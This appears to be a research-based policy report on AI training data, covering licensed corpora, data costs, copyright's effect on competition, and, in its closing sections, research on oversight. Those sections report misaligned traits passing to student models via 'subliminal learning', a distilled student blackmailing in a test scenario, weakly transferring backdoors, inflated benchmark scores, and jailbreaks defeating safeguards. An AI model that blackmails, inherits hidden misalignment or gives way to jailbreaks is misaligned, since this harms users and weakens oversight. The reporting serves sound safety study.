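Developers don't need permission to use text whose copyright has expired or whose owner lets everyone reuse it. Several groups have collected this openly licensed text to find out how good a model they can train on it.

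*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of openly licensed training data. The researchers gathered eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, code, government documents, old books and transcripts of openly licensed videos. They excluded works whose licences forbid commercial use. They also excluded text generated by language models, because those models had usually trained on unlicensed work. By this standard, most of the synthetic data other developers rely on isn't legally clean.

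The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the collection, Comma v0.1-1T on 1 trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on 2 trillion. Both performed about as well as models of the same size trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text, such as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2. The Comma models did relatively well on code and academic knowledge but worse on tests of everyday common sense, probably because the collection contains few personal blogs, how-to guides or discussions of hobbies and sport.

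Llama 2 came out in 2023, so although Comma matched it in 2025, Comma was well behind the best models of its size by then. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for instance, scored much higher, but Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while Comma's researchers had to repeat some of their sources many times to reach 2 trillion. Their experiment suggests that openly licensed text is good enough token for token, at least for a small model, but that there isn't enough of it.

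*Common Corpus* (2026), by Langlais and colleagues, describes a collection of similar size, about 2 trillion tokens in many languages. More than two fifths of it is old books, newspapers and other cultural works. In the United States, copyright has expired on everything published before 1931, so a developer can legally train on *The Great Gatsby* but not on most novels written since. A model can learn history from old newspapers, but they contain scanning errors, and a model trained mainly on them would repeat outdated medical claims.

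KL3M goes further in avoiding legal risk. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito et al., 2025) describes 132 million documents from 16 sources, mostly official ones such as court decisions, regulations and patents. The first KL3M models were small and intended for legal and financial work, and in 2024 they became the first language models that Fairly Trained certified. The dataset suits tasks such as classifying contracts for a law firm, but it would be a poor basis for a general chatbot, which also has to know about everyday subjects such as cooking and football.

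Synthetic data can make openly licensed text more useful. According to *It's All Training*, researchers have closed the performance gap for small models by combining open collections with instruction datasets, which contain example requests and responses. Models write much of the data in such datasets. A developer that could use only openly licensed human text would therefore probably generate a lot more text from it, as Pleias did when it built SYNTH from Wikipedia articles.

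### What it costs to respect opt-outs

Many website owners now use robots.txt to tell AI companies not to crawl their sites. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within a year these restrictions had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset. Owners of the most valuable text are more likely to object, and the figure was at least 28% among C4's most important and actively maintained sources.

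In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how excluding websites that block AI crawlers from training data affects a model's performance. They trained pairs of models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on web data that included those sites and one on web data without them, and called the difference in performance the data compliance gap. The gap was close to zero for general knowledge, but excluding major publishers made the model worse in specialised fields such as biomedical research.

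The results probably understate how much a frontier developer would lose, because models this small remember few obscure facts anyway. The results also reflect the opt-outs in force in January 2025, and more owners have had both reason and tools to opt out since then.

A group of Swiss universities has since respected opt-outs at a larger scale with Apertus, a family of open models released in September 2025. The models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The universities applied the January 2025 opt-outs even to older crawls, so they removed a page copied in 2018 if its site had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025. This removed less than a tenth of the English web text. They also skipped a small share of tokens when calculating the model's error, which makes it harder for the model to learn passages word for word.

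The larger Apertus model was trained on a similar amount of text to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and, before post-training, scored about as well on general language tests. It was weaker than the best open models at mathematics and code. Synthetic data works best in those subjects, so the weakness is probably due more to training methods than to missing web pages.

Apertus is good evidence that developers could comply with the EU's opt-out system as it stood in early 2025 and still train a model. It doesn't show that they could do so under a general licence rule, because the Swiss team still trained on a huge number of copyrighted pages whose owners hadn't opted out.

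### Norway's test

*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) directly tests what copyrighted books and newspapers add to a model. Norway's National Library keeps a copy of almost everything published in the country, which made it possible to compare models trained with and without the copyrighted material.

Adding protected books and newspapers improved the models' performance on a broad set of Norwegian tests. Fiction didn't seem to help and may have made the models slightly worse. Novels could still be useful for training, since the tests measured skills such as answering questions and summarising text, and only a little creative writing. But the results suggest that a developer with a limited budget should license non-fiction and newspapers first.

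The gain was smaller when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model, than when they trained from scratch. Mistral 7B may already have learned some of what the Norwegian books would have added, perhaps from similar books in other languages. If so, developers that could keep their old models would lose less from a restriction than new companies would.

### The price of a trillion tokens

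Developers will compare all these options with the cost of generating text. A trillion tokens is a convenient amount, equal to ten million books of 100,000 tokens (about 75,000 words) each. Several published prices give a rough idea of what that would cost:

- The *Bartz* settlement works out at about $3,100 a book. This isn't a licence price, but people often use it as one.
- In November 2024 the Authors Guild reported that HarperCollins was offering authors a deal to license their non-fiction books to an AI company for three years. The company would pay $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher.
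- Daniela Braga, who runs the data marketplace Defined.ai, told Reuters in 2024 that the going rate for text was $0.001 a word. At that rate, a 75,000-word book costs $75.
- Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars to acquire and scan millions of books within about a year, according to the Washington Post report quoted in beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up’s plan to scan and dispose of millions*. The exact figures are secret, but $10 to $50 a book is a reasonable guess. Commercial price guides cited by SmarterArticles start at about ten cents a page, or $30 for a book of 300 pages.
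- In late 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.42 for every million tokens its V3.2 model wrote. Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model.

| Source of text | Unit price | Cost of 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Licence at HarperCollins's price | $5,000 a book | $50 billion |
| *Bartz* settlement figure | $3,100 a book | $31 billion |
| Licence at Defined.ai's rate | $0.001 a word | $750 million |
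| Buying and scanning | $10 to $50 a book | $100 million to $500 million |
| Generating with Claude Opus 4.5 | $25 per million tokens | $25 million |
| Generating with DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.42 per million tokens | $420,000 |

The two licence prices differ by a factor of almost 70. HarperCollins was licensing selected books with their authors' consent, while the Defined.ai rate covers many kinds of text. Nobody has tried to license ten million books at once. A developer buying that many would presumably get a discount, unless publishers realised it had no legal alternative.

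Buying and scanning books also takes time. A single contractor would need two and a half years to scan ten million books at the fastest rate in Project Panama's plans, two million in six months, and ten years at the slowest. A developer with enough chips can generate a trillion synthetic tokens in weeks.

Generating text costs far less than scanning books, even after some adjustments to its price. A developer that uses its own model pays only for computing, which should cost less than a commercial price that includes profit. Rephrasing existing text would add $280,000 at DeepSeek's price, because the model also has to read a trillion tokens. If a verifier rejects nine attempts out of ten, the cost of writing rises tenfold, to $4.2 million.

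Licence fees would also be large compared with the computing bill. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations. Rented chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, at $2 an hour per chip, would do this for a little over $800,000. At the Defined.ai rate, the text would cost about 900 times as much as one training pass over it. The developer could reuse the text for later models, but only while the licence lasted.

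### Why a generated token is worth less

Developers buy books even though generated text is cheaper at these prices, because a trillion generated tokens contain less information than ten million books.

If a developer expanded its seed text a thousandfold, as Pleias did for SYNTH, it could produce a trillion tokens from 1 billion tokens of human text, or 10,000 books. Licensing those books at HarperCollins's price would cost $50 million, while buying and scanning them at $25 each would cost $250,000. Generating the synthetic text would add $420,000, for totals of about $50.4 million and $670,000. Both are far below the cost of licensing or scanning ten million books, but the model would learn only the contents of 10,000 books, rephrased in many ways.

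Whether that is enough depends on how much the other 9,990,000 books would have added. In a document Friedman quotes, Anthropic said that having every book was more valuable than having a smaller number of the most acclaimed ones. But it didn't focus on self-published books, which it considered lower quality.

This makes human and synthetic text partly complementary. A developer that pays $5,000 for a textbook has a good reason to generate a thousand exercises from it, while one that can scrape another textbook for free may not bother. Higher licence prices could lead developers to buy fewer books and generate more text from each.

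The licence would have to allow the developer to make exercises from the book. A publisher that sells a three-year right to train on a book may not intend the developer to produce a permanent substitute for it. If the developer has to delete the book when the licence expires, the contract should specify whether the developer must also delete the exercises. Publishers could charge more for letting developers keep them, or refuse.

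Developers will pay far more for new facts, which a model can't generate, than for synthetic text. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. If the newspaper publishes 47.5 million tokens a year, as Sag's comparison with Llama 3 implies, the lower figure comes to about 42 cents a token, or a million times DeepSeek's price. This overstates the difference a little, because Amazon also gets recipes, sports coverage and the right to show summaries to its customers.

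## Which developers would gain or lose

A stricter copyright rule would hurt some developers much more than others. Companies that already have strong models could use them to write replacement text, and the richest could pay for licences that a start-up couldn't. But those companies also have the most to lose in court over what they have already copied. Who would gain overall depends mainly on whether the rule covers only future training.

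### The advantage of an old model

Suppose a general licence rule takes effect in 2029 and leaves existing models alone. One company trained a model on 15 trillion tokens of human text in 2027. Another opens in 2030 and can find only 2 trillion tokens that are openly licensed or affordable. The older company can use those 2 trillion tokens too, and it can use its 2027 model to generate trillions more, create practice problems and grade a new model's attempts at them. The newcomer can't legally build a model like that, because the rule now forbids the training that produced it.

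The newcomer can use the best open-weight model as a teacher, though, so its handicap is the gap between that model and the best private one. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank, gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 163 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scores 158. A five-point gap matters to a company that wants to sell the best model, but it is a far smaller handicap than having no teacher.

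Some large companies also have human text that nobody else can get. *Worried About AI Monopoly?* (Carrier and Slater, 2025) points out that the terms of service at Meta and Google let them train on what users post. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram each have more than a billion users. Google has also spent hundreds of millions of dollars scanning 40 million books. But it borrowed many of them from libraries, and the courts that approved the project in the 2010s were ruling on a search engine, so Google would still have to argue that it may train on the scans.

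### The same bill for three companies

A licence for a fixed collection of text can cost the same whether the finished model has a thousand users or a billion. A licensing bill of $1 billion a year would cover about 200,000 books at HarperCollins's price or over a trillion tokens at Defined.ai's.

In October 2025 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI was aiming for $13 billion in revenue that year and expected to burn $8.5 billion in cash, which implies spending of about $21.5 billion. The French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion (about $2 billion) in September 2025. Arcee, the small American company behind Trinity Large, said it had built its whole Trinity family for about $20 million, including salaries.

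| Company | Money available or spent | $1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $21.5 billion (spending, 2025) | 5% |
| Mistral | $2 billion (one funding round) | 50% |
| Arcee | $20 million (entire model family) | 5,000% |

The cost per user differs even more. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so the bill would come to $1.25 per user. For a newcomer with 5 million users, it would come to $200 per user, or ten months of a $20 subscription.

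This comparison exaggerates the barrier if publishers can charge customers different prices. Arcee would never buy a billion dollars' worth of text, and a publisher would rather sell it a small licence for $50,000 than nothing. The comparison is more realistic if a collecting society charges everyone the same flat fee.

Small companies would also struggle with the work of licensing, because finding out who holds the rights takes a lawyer about as long for a start-up as for Google. Carrier and Slater note that no official registry lists all copyrighted works and their owners, and that most books still in copyright are out of print. Old publishing contracts often don't make clear whether the author or the publisher controls the right to license a book for AI training.

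### Exclusive deals and closed outputs

An exclusive licence stops rivals from licensing the same data, however much they would pay. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) accuse powerful technology companies of "locking up data through exclusive agreements". Macpherson works for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, and Tumadóttir for Creative Commons, which writes widely used open licences.

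Publishers usually earn more by selling to several developers than to just one. If five developers would each pay $20 million for an archive, one of them would have to offer over $100 million for an exclusive deal to be worthwhile to the publisher. A developer would pay that much only if its rivals couldn't find or generate a good substitute. Exclusive deals are therefore most likely for current news and specialist data, which are the hardest to replace with synthetic data.

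A non-exclusive deal can still keep competitors out. Reddit sold access to both Google and OpenAI, but in 2024 it began blocking search engines that hadn't made a deal. 404 Media reported that Google was then the only major search engine showing fresh results from Reddit.

A newcomer that couldn't copy the web or afford licences might try to distill a leading model by training on its answers, but the model's terms of service usually forbid this. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that if American companies produced only models that nobody could distill, this would "artificially protect two or three frontier labs" while disadvantaging everyone else. A copyright limit would make distillation more attractive, and so make that protection more valuable.

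### What would help newcomers

Open-weight teachers do most to reduce the incumbents' advantage, but other things could help too.

A compulsory licence priced as a share of revenue would remove most of the fixed cost, unless it had a high minimum fee. At 2%, OpenAI would have owed $260 million on its 2025 revenue target, and a start-up with $10 million in revenue would owe $200,000. The licence would also prevent exclusive deals.

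Newcomers can also choose markets where a model can be trained on little text. A company building a model for telecommunications engineers can license a few thousand manuals and generate exercises from them, much as Pleias did with technical standards. The company doesn't have to match a frontier model's knowledge of unrelated subjects.

Damages for past training would fall mainly on established companies. Anthropic has already paid $1.5 billion for its pirated books, a liability that a new start-up would not have. But a rich company can survive a lawsuit that would put a small one out of business, even if their defences are equally good. Ross closed in early 2021, more than five years before the appeals court ruled, and blamed the cost of fighting Thomson Reuters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that even a settlement could do significant harm if it undermined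 fair use protections for research.

### The competition argument in court

Groups on both sides of the OpenAI litigation say their preferred ruling would limit the power of large companies. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 29 outside briefs for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and eight for neither side.

The U.S. Department of Justice, which filed a brief supporting OpenAI, warns of an oligopoly if only the largest companies can pay for licences. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups and has long worried about how licence fees would affect them, and the industry group Chamber of Progress also filed briefs for OpenAI, Rijo reports.

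Carrier and Slater make the same argument in more detail, and add that the sellers are concentrated too. Universal Music owns the publishing rights to more than 5 million songs, and Getty claims 625 million items in its collection. They cite the legal scholar Xiyin Tang, who expects costlier licences to produce a "bilateral oligopolistic market", with a few big buyers facing a few big sellers. They also point out that limits on copyright have often helped challengers. Courts allowed Connectix, for example, to copy Sony's console software while developing a program that played PlayStation games on ordinary computers. (Slater used to work on policy at Google.)

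The plaintiffs' side sees fair use as favoring big business. The Association of American Publishers and its allies told the court that broad fair use transfers value to industries that "neither incurred the costs nor assumed the risks" of producing the works, according to Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*. A New York Times spokesperson accused the administration of siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar companies", as quoted by Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Justice Department backs OpenAI in copyright fight with The New York Times*.

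Kang reports that the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, argues that unlicensed copying is a competition problem. The problem could arise among AI companies as well as between AI companies and publishers. A start-up that pays for its training data has higher costs than a rival that takes the same text for free, so a lenient rule can put the company that asked permission at a disadvantage. Hendrix lists the economist Joseph Stiglitz among those who joined briefs for the plaintiffs.

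Much of this disagreement arises because the Justice Department is worried about competition between AI developers, while the publishers are worried about the balance of power between developers and themselves. Licences could make the AI industry more concentrated and also keep more newspapers in business.

Smaller publishers could gain or lose. The department says that licence fees would favour their larger competitors. Abu-Fadel notes that small publishers have received little licensing money from OpenAI and can rarely afford to sue, but that a favourable precedent could give them more leverage.

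The department also notes in a footnote to its filing that publishers can sell access to paywalled and real-time content whether or not training is fair use. A win for OpenAI would therefore be of limited help to small developers, because the largest companies would keep an advantage in buying news even if training on public text remained free.

Large developers' opposition to licences is weak evidence that licences would help newcomers. CCIA, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, says that copyright shouldn't shield established copyright owners from competition. Large developers could oppose licences even if licences would protect them from rivals, because a fee can reduce a company's profits while hurting its rivals more, and only companies that have already trained models face damages for doing so.

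The US Copyright Office has been more comfortable with licensing than the Justice Department. Its May 2025 report recommended letting licensing markets develop without government intervention, and considering extended collective licensing where they failed. The Office was also concerned that copyright owners who negotiate together may break antitrust law, and thought that guidance from the Justice Department would help. The department has since taken a different approach by backing fair use for AI training in the OpenAI copyright litigation. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* describes this as apparently the federal government's first direct intervention in such cases.

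Some supporters of licensing share the fear of concentration. The law professors Nguyen and Porter reject fair use and want class actions to lead to fair licensing schemes, but they warn that licences could create "moats around knowledge".

### What economic models add

A standard model of competition shows when a licence fee would keep companies out. In the Cournot model, identical companies choose how much to sell, and with *n* of them in the market each earns *S*/(*n* + 1)² before fixed costs, where *S* measures the size of the market. New companies enter until the next one couldn't cover its fixed costs *F* and licence fee *L*. The number of companies is therefore

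*n* = √(*S*/(*F* + *L*)) − 1, rounded down

Suppose *S* is $100 billion and a licence costs $1 billion:

| Other fixed costs | Companies without the licence fee | Companies with it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 9 | 6 |
| $10 billion | 2 | 2 |

The same licence fee removes a third of the companies from the cheaper market and none from the expensive one. If training a frontier model already costs many billions, computing costs will keep out most newcomers whatever the copyright rule is. Licence fees would matter more in the market for smaller and more specialised models.

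Joshua Gans, an economist who filed a brief on OpenAI's side, published an economic model in 2024 of how copyright rules for AI training affect society as a whole. In it, copyright protection produces better results than no protection for small AI models, whose developers can negotiate with copyright owners. For large models, whose developers can't, which is better depends on how much training harms the owners and how much their work improves the model. Gans found that deciding fair use after the event could do better than either fixed rule.

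Alex Yang and Angela Zhang, also in 2024, studied how a rule affects the supply of new writing. In their model, letting AI companies train on existing work for free benefits everyone when training data is abundant, but can hurt both creators and consumers when it is scarce. In a 2025 model by Stiglitz and Maxim Ventura-Bolet, news publishers may cut back on producing truthful information if AI companies take their readers and the law doesn't protect their work.

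Synthetic data would complicate all these results, because a developer that can generate a substitute won't pay more for a licence than the substitute costs. Suppose an established company could use its best model to replace a publisher's archive for $200 million, while a newcomer with a weaker teacher model would need $600 million because it would have to generate more data and discard more of it. The publisher could charge the newcomer up to three times as much for the same archive. Synthetic data would keep licence prices down for everyone, but most for the companies with the best teacher models.

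### American limits and Chinese developers

Chinese developers would probably gain ground if American law restricted training and they kept training as they do now. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require developers to respect intellectual property in training, but the US Justice Department doubts that foreign competitors would face the same constraint in practice.

How much Chinese developers would gain depends on how much they rely on American models. Suppose a copyright limit delays American developers by six months. If Chinese developers make all their progress independently, they gain six months on the Americans. If half their progress comes from distilling American models, they are also delayed by about three months, so they gain only about three. So the people most worried about distillation should be less worried that copyright limits would help China, although American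 officials often raise both concerns together.

Anthropic gives the most specific estimate of this reliance. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, said in July that the United States was six to nine months ahead, but could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" if Chinese companies hadn't distilled its models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Those ranges imply that distillation gained Chinese developers three months to a year. Chhabra didn't explain how Anthropic arrived at its figures, and the company was lobbying for tighter export controls.

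SCSP's evidence of distillation relies heavily on Anthropic's counts. Anthropic accused three companies in February and has since added Alibaba, bringing the total to at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes more than 28.8 million of these, made between 22 April and 5 June 2026, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. If those exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would contain about 58 billion tokens. That is less than 0.2% of the amount Alibaba used to train Qwen 3, though the text could still teach a model particular skills.

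SCSP also compares the best American and Chinese models on Epoch's index. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP acknowledges that this comparison can't show how much of the Chinese models' progress came from distillation. The timing is another reason for caution, since Alibaba's alleged campaign began more than a year after the gap had almost closed. But US agencies say that extraction began by late 2024, so distillation could still have contributed to the last part of the Chinese models' earlier gains.

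Fedasiuk thinks distillation explains less than Washington believes and that stopping it would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress". He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot developed its own method for running many agents at once. Two examples aren't enough to measure how much Chinese developers owe to American models, but they show that copying isn't the whole explanation. Fedasiuk and Chhabra may not disagree much, because losing a few months' progress counts as slowing down.

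Chinese models also matter to the American companies trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Fedasiuk reports that Chinese open models now handle most of the world's AI workloads, and that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should "absolutely" use them when they are cheaper. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers. If sanctions stopped American start-ups from using those models, a copyright limit would hurt them more, because they would lose the best models to distill from as well as the human text. Fedasiuk wants the government to punish fraud and leave ordinary distillation alone, which would avoid most of this damage.

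### How the four outcomes compare

The general licence rule would probably favour established companies most if it required consent or a large flat fee. The existing-model rule would favour them least.

| Rank | Outcome | Main effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General licence rule | Established companies keep teachers that newcomers can't legally reproduce |
| 2 | Competing-use rule | Newcomers have to license news and reference works, but keep most of the web |
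| 3 | Lawful-copy rule | Newcomers have to buy or scan books |
| 4 | Existing-model rule | Established companies may lose their teachers or owe heavy damages |

The form of payment could change this order. A general licence that cost a fixed share of revenue would belong near the lawful-copy rule.

The competing-use rule's effect on different developers is the hardest to predict. It could be especially tough on specialised start-ups like Ross, since a tool that does one job is more likely than a general chatbot to compete directly with the source of its training data. But if judges accepted the market dilution argument, general chatbots would be at greater risk because people use them to produce so much text.

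The lawful-copy rule has a modest effect because a newcomer can start small. At $25 each, 100,000 scanned books cost $2.5 million, a serious expense for Arcee but one it could fund more easily than a billion-dollar licence fee.

The existing-model rule would also hurt newcomers if it covered open-weight models. Every developer would then have to start again without a teacher model to distil from, and the companies with the most money for licences and chips would recover first. Heavy damages without an order against the models would instead favour newcomers, at least if the established companies struggled to pay.

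Figures on market share could test this ranking after a ruling. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares. If four developers had 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index would be

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

If the smallest developer shut down and the largest took its customers, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would rise to 3,800. US antitrust agencies consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

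An increase after a ruling wouldn't prove that copyright caused it, because rising computing costs would have the same effect. A better test would compare the number of companies training models from scratch in the United States with the number in Japan, before and after the American rule changed. If the ranking is right, a consent rule should reduce the number of American entrants relative to Japan's, while a revenue-based payment should have little effect. Researchers would also need to count the companies that start from someone else's open-weight model, or they would mistake a change in method for a fall in competition.

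Contract prices would show whether small developers pay more per token than large ones for the same text, but most licensing contracts are confidential. Music, which is easier to license than text, may provide an earlier test. If Klay and other newcomers win customers from Suno and Udio, needing licences from a few large owners can't be an overwhelming barrier to them.

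## What the shift would do to oversight

Outsiders learn about a model by testing it and by finding out what it trained on. Anyone can download Common Crawl and search it, but a company's generated text usually stays on its own servers, and it may carry traits of the model that wrote it. However, a developer that generates its data can choose what goes in and log where each document came from, which nobody can do for the whole web. More synthetic data could help or hurt oversight, depending largely on what records developers keep and which ones they must publish.

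### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any answer that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

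Harmful traits passed the same way. The researchers trained a GPT-4.1 teacher on insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers on other subjects. Even after they removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output, a student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions. The original model gave none.

Filtering fails because no single answer contains anything objectionable. Some of the signal lies in how often the teacher model uses each number. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only those frequencies. These random lists passed on 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but at most 36% in OLMo models.

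The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher's parameters are θ + δ, where θ is the shared starting point and δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into the resulting change in outputs. A student that starts at θ and takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs changes its parameters by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

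δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*δ = η‖*J*δ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore usually moves towards the teacher, and never away from it, whatever the training prompts are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this result. If the student starts from different parameters, its *J* also differs and the guarantee no longer holds.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect more concretely. Telling a teacher model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and a student model trained on numbers the teacher generates learns roughly the same shift. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher, the student no longer picked up the preference from the numbers. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why the effect rarely transfers between them.

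Later experiments confirmed the effect but found it inconsistent. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the original method worked well in only one of four models and failed to transfer a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a teacher that favoured crimson named it as their favourite colour 65% of the time, but students of a teacher that favoured owls named owls only 9% of the time.

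Tang and colleagues measured how much the shared starting point matters by training thousands of students and comparing each with control students whose teachers had no preference:

| Relation between teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Their median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
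| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can occur without a shared base model, but it is small. The models tested were tiny and had harmless preferences, and nobody has published a similar measurement for frontier models.

The table suggests that the synthetic data a copyright limit would encourage is less risky than some that developers already use. To replace web pages, a developer would normally use an old model to write text for a new one with fresh random parameters. The risk is greater in post-training, where a developer may fine-tune a base model on answers from another version of it. Developers do this whatever the copyright rules are. Reinforcement learning can also transfer traits. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge's hidden preference could reach a student through the judge's scores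 alone, but detected no transfer when the judge was a different model.

An auditor who knew about a teacher model's trait might still look for the wrong thing in the student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 preferences in each category and tracked how the students' preferences changed. In 75% of 900 cases, some other preference grew more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could produce a student whose preference for green grew more than its preference for emerald.

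### Habits that survive filtering

Commercial models also inherit ordinary habits from their teacher models. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Models write much of the data for supervised fine-tuning, so which model wrote it matters a good deal for safety.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a test of this in which the team fine-tuned a Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from the open Olmo project and varied only which model wrote the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the student often doubted that it was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived office scenario. Both behaviors largely disappeared when the team used Olmo's own answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

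Deleting the examples that teach the habit, the obvious remedy, had almost no effect. After the team deleted the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date, the student was as confused about the year as before. Keeping those prompts but replacing the answers with Olmo's removed the confusion. When a developer deletes examples, the student seems to learn the habit from related behaviour in the rest of the data. The team doesn't know whether the student generalises from milder versions of the habit or infers from the other answers what sort of assistant it should be, but it does count the experiment as evidence against subliminal learning, because teacher and student had different starting parameters.

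*Open distillation of hereditary traits*, by Arthur Conmy, describes a similar result with open models. When tested on subjects the Chinese government censors, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 denies about 44% of the documented facts. Conmy trained a small Llama model on Qwen's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts, after removing the four answers a classifier flagged as sensitive to China. The Llama model still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before this training. Adding 660 questions about China to the training data, with honest answers from a different teacher model, reduced this to about 5%.

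CTGT, a San Francisco company, got the opposite result with another pair of models. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that CTGT distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash and tested the student on 152 pairs of prompts. The student answered questions about Uyghur detention that its teacher had evaded. CTGT studied only one pairing and didn't work out why the censorship failed to transfer. Some of Conmy's attempts also failed, including one to pass a tendency to blackmail from Gemma to a Qwen base model. A regulator therefore can't infer a model's behaviour from a list of its teachers, though the list would help it decide what to test.

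### Tracing a model's ancestors

It is hard to list every model that a distilled model learned from, directly or indirectly, because its teacher models had teachers of their own. Suppose every model learns from three others. Going back four generations gives 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 ancestors to document. If each ancestor's records had an independent 95% chance of being complete, the chance that all 120 were complete would be about 0.2%. In practice, some ancestors would appear more than once, so there would be fewer to document, but some of the most popular teacher models have the least documentation.

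Even a well-documented synthetic dataset can be impossible to trace fully. Pleias released SYNTH publicly and identified the Wikipedia articles behind it, so anyone can check its answers against their sources. But according to *It's All Training*, Pleias generated it with help from Google's Gemma and a frontier model. Google hasn't released Gemma's training data, so outsiders can't trace SYNTH's origins any further.

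Missing history also makes test results harder to interpret. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teachers that trained on benchmark questions and then wrote unrelated material for their students. One student, a small Gemma model, raised its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 29% to 36% without training on any of them. A developer could truthfully report that its training data contained no test questions and still have an inflated score. Backdoors that make a model refuse in response to a secret trigger passed only weakly from teacher to student through written text, but more strongly through the teacher's probabilities.

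Watermarks could restore some of the ability to trace a model's training data. A teacher model can slightly favour certain words in a pattern that readers won't notice but software can detect. In 2024 Sander and colleagues at Meta showed that a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of this pattern. Their test could detect those traces with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. This would mainly help a teacher's owner prove that somebody copied the model. The owner has to add the watermark in advance, and rephrasing the text with another model may remove it.

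### Safeguards in distilled models

Even a complete record of which models were distilled from which wouldn't show whether a student model has its teacher's safeguards. Anthropic claims that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", but it published no measurements.

The claim is true almost by definition for some safeguards. Anthropic can monitor Claude's users, block dangerous requests with separate filters and close accounts. A student model can't learn these safeguards through distillation because they aren't part of Claude's answers. It can learn refusals if its training data includes them, but the campaigns Anthropic described concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use, so their data probably contained few.

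Government tests have found weak safeguards in models from two of the accused companies. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST, which houses CAISI, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models.

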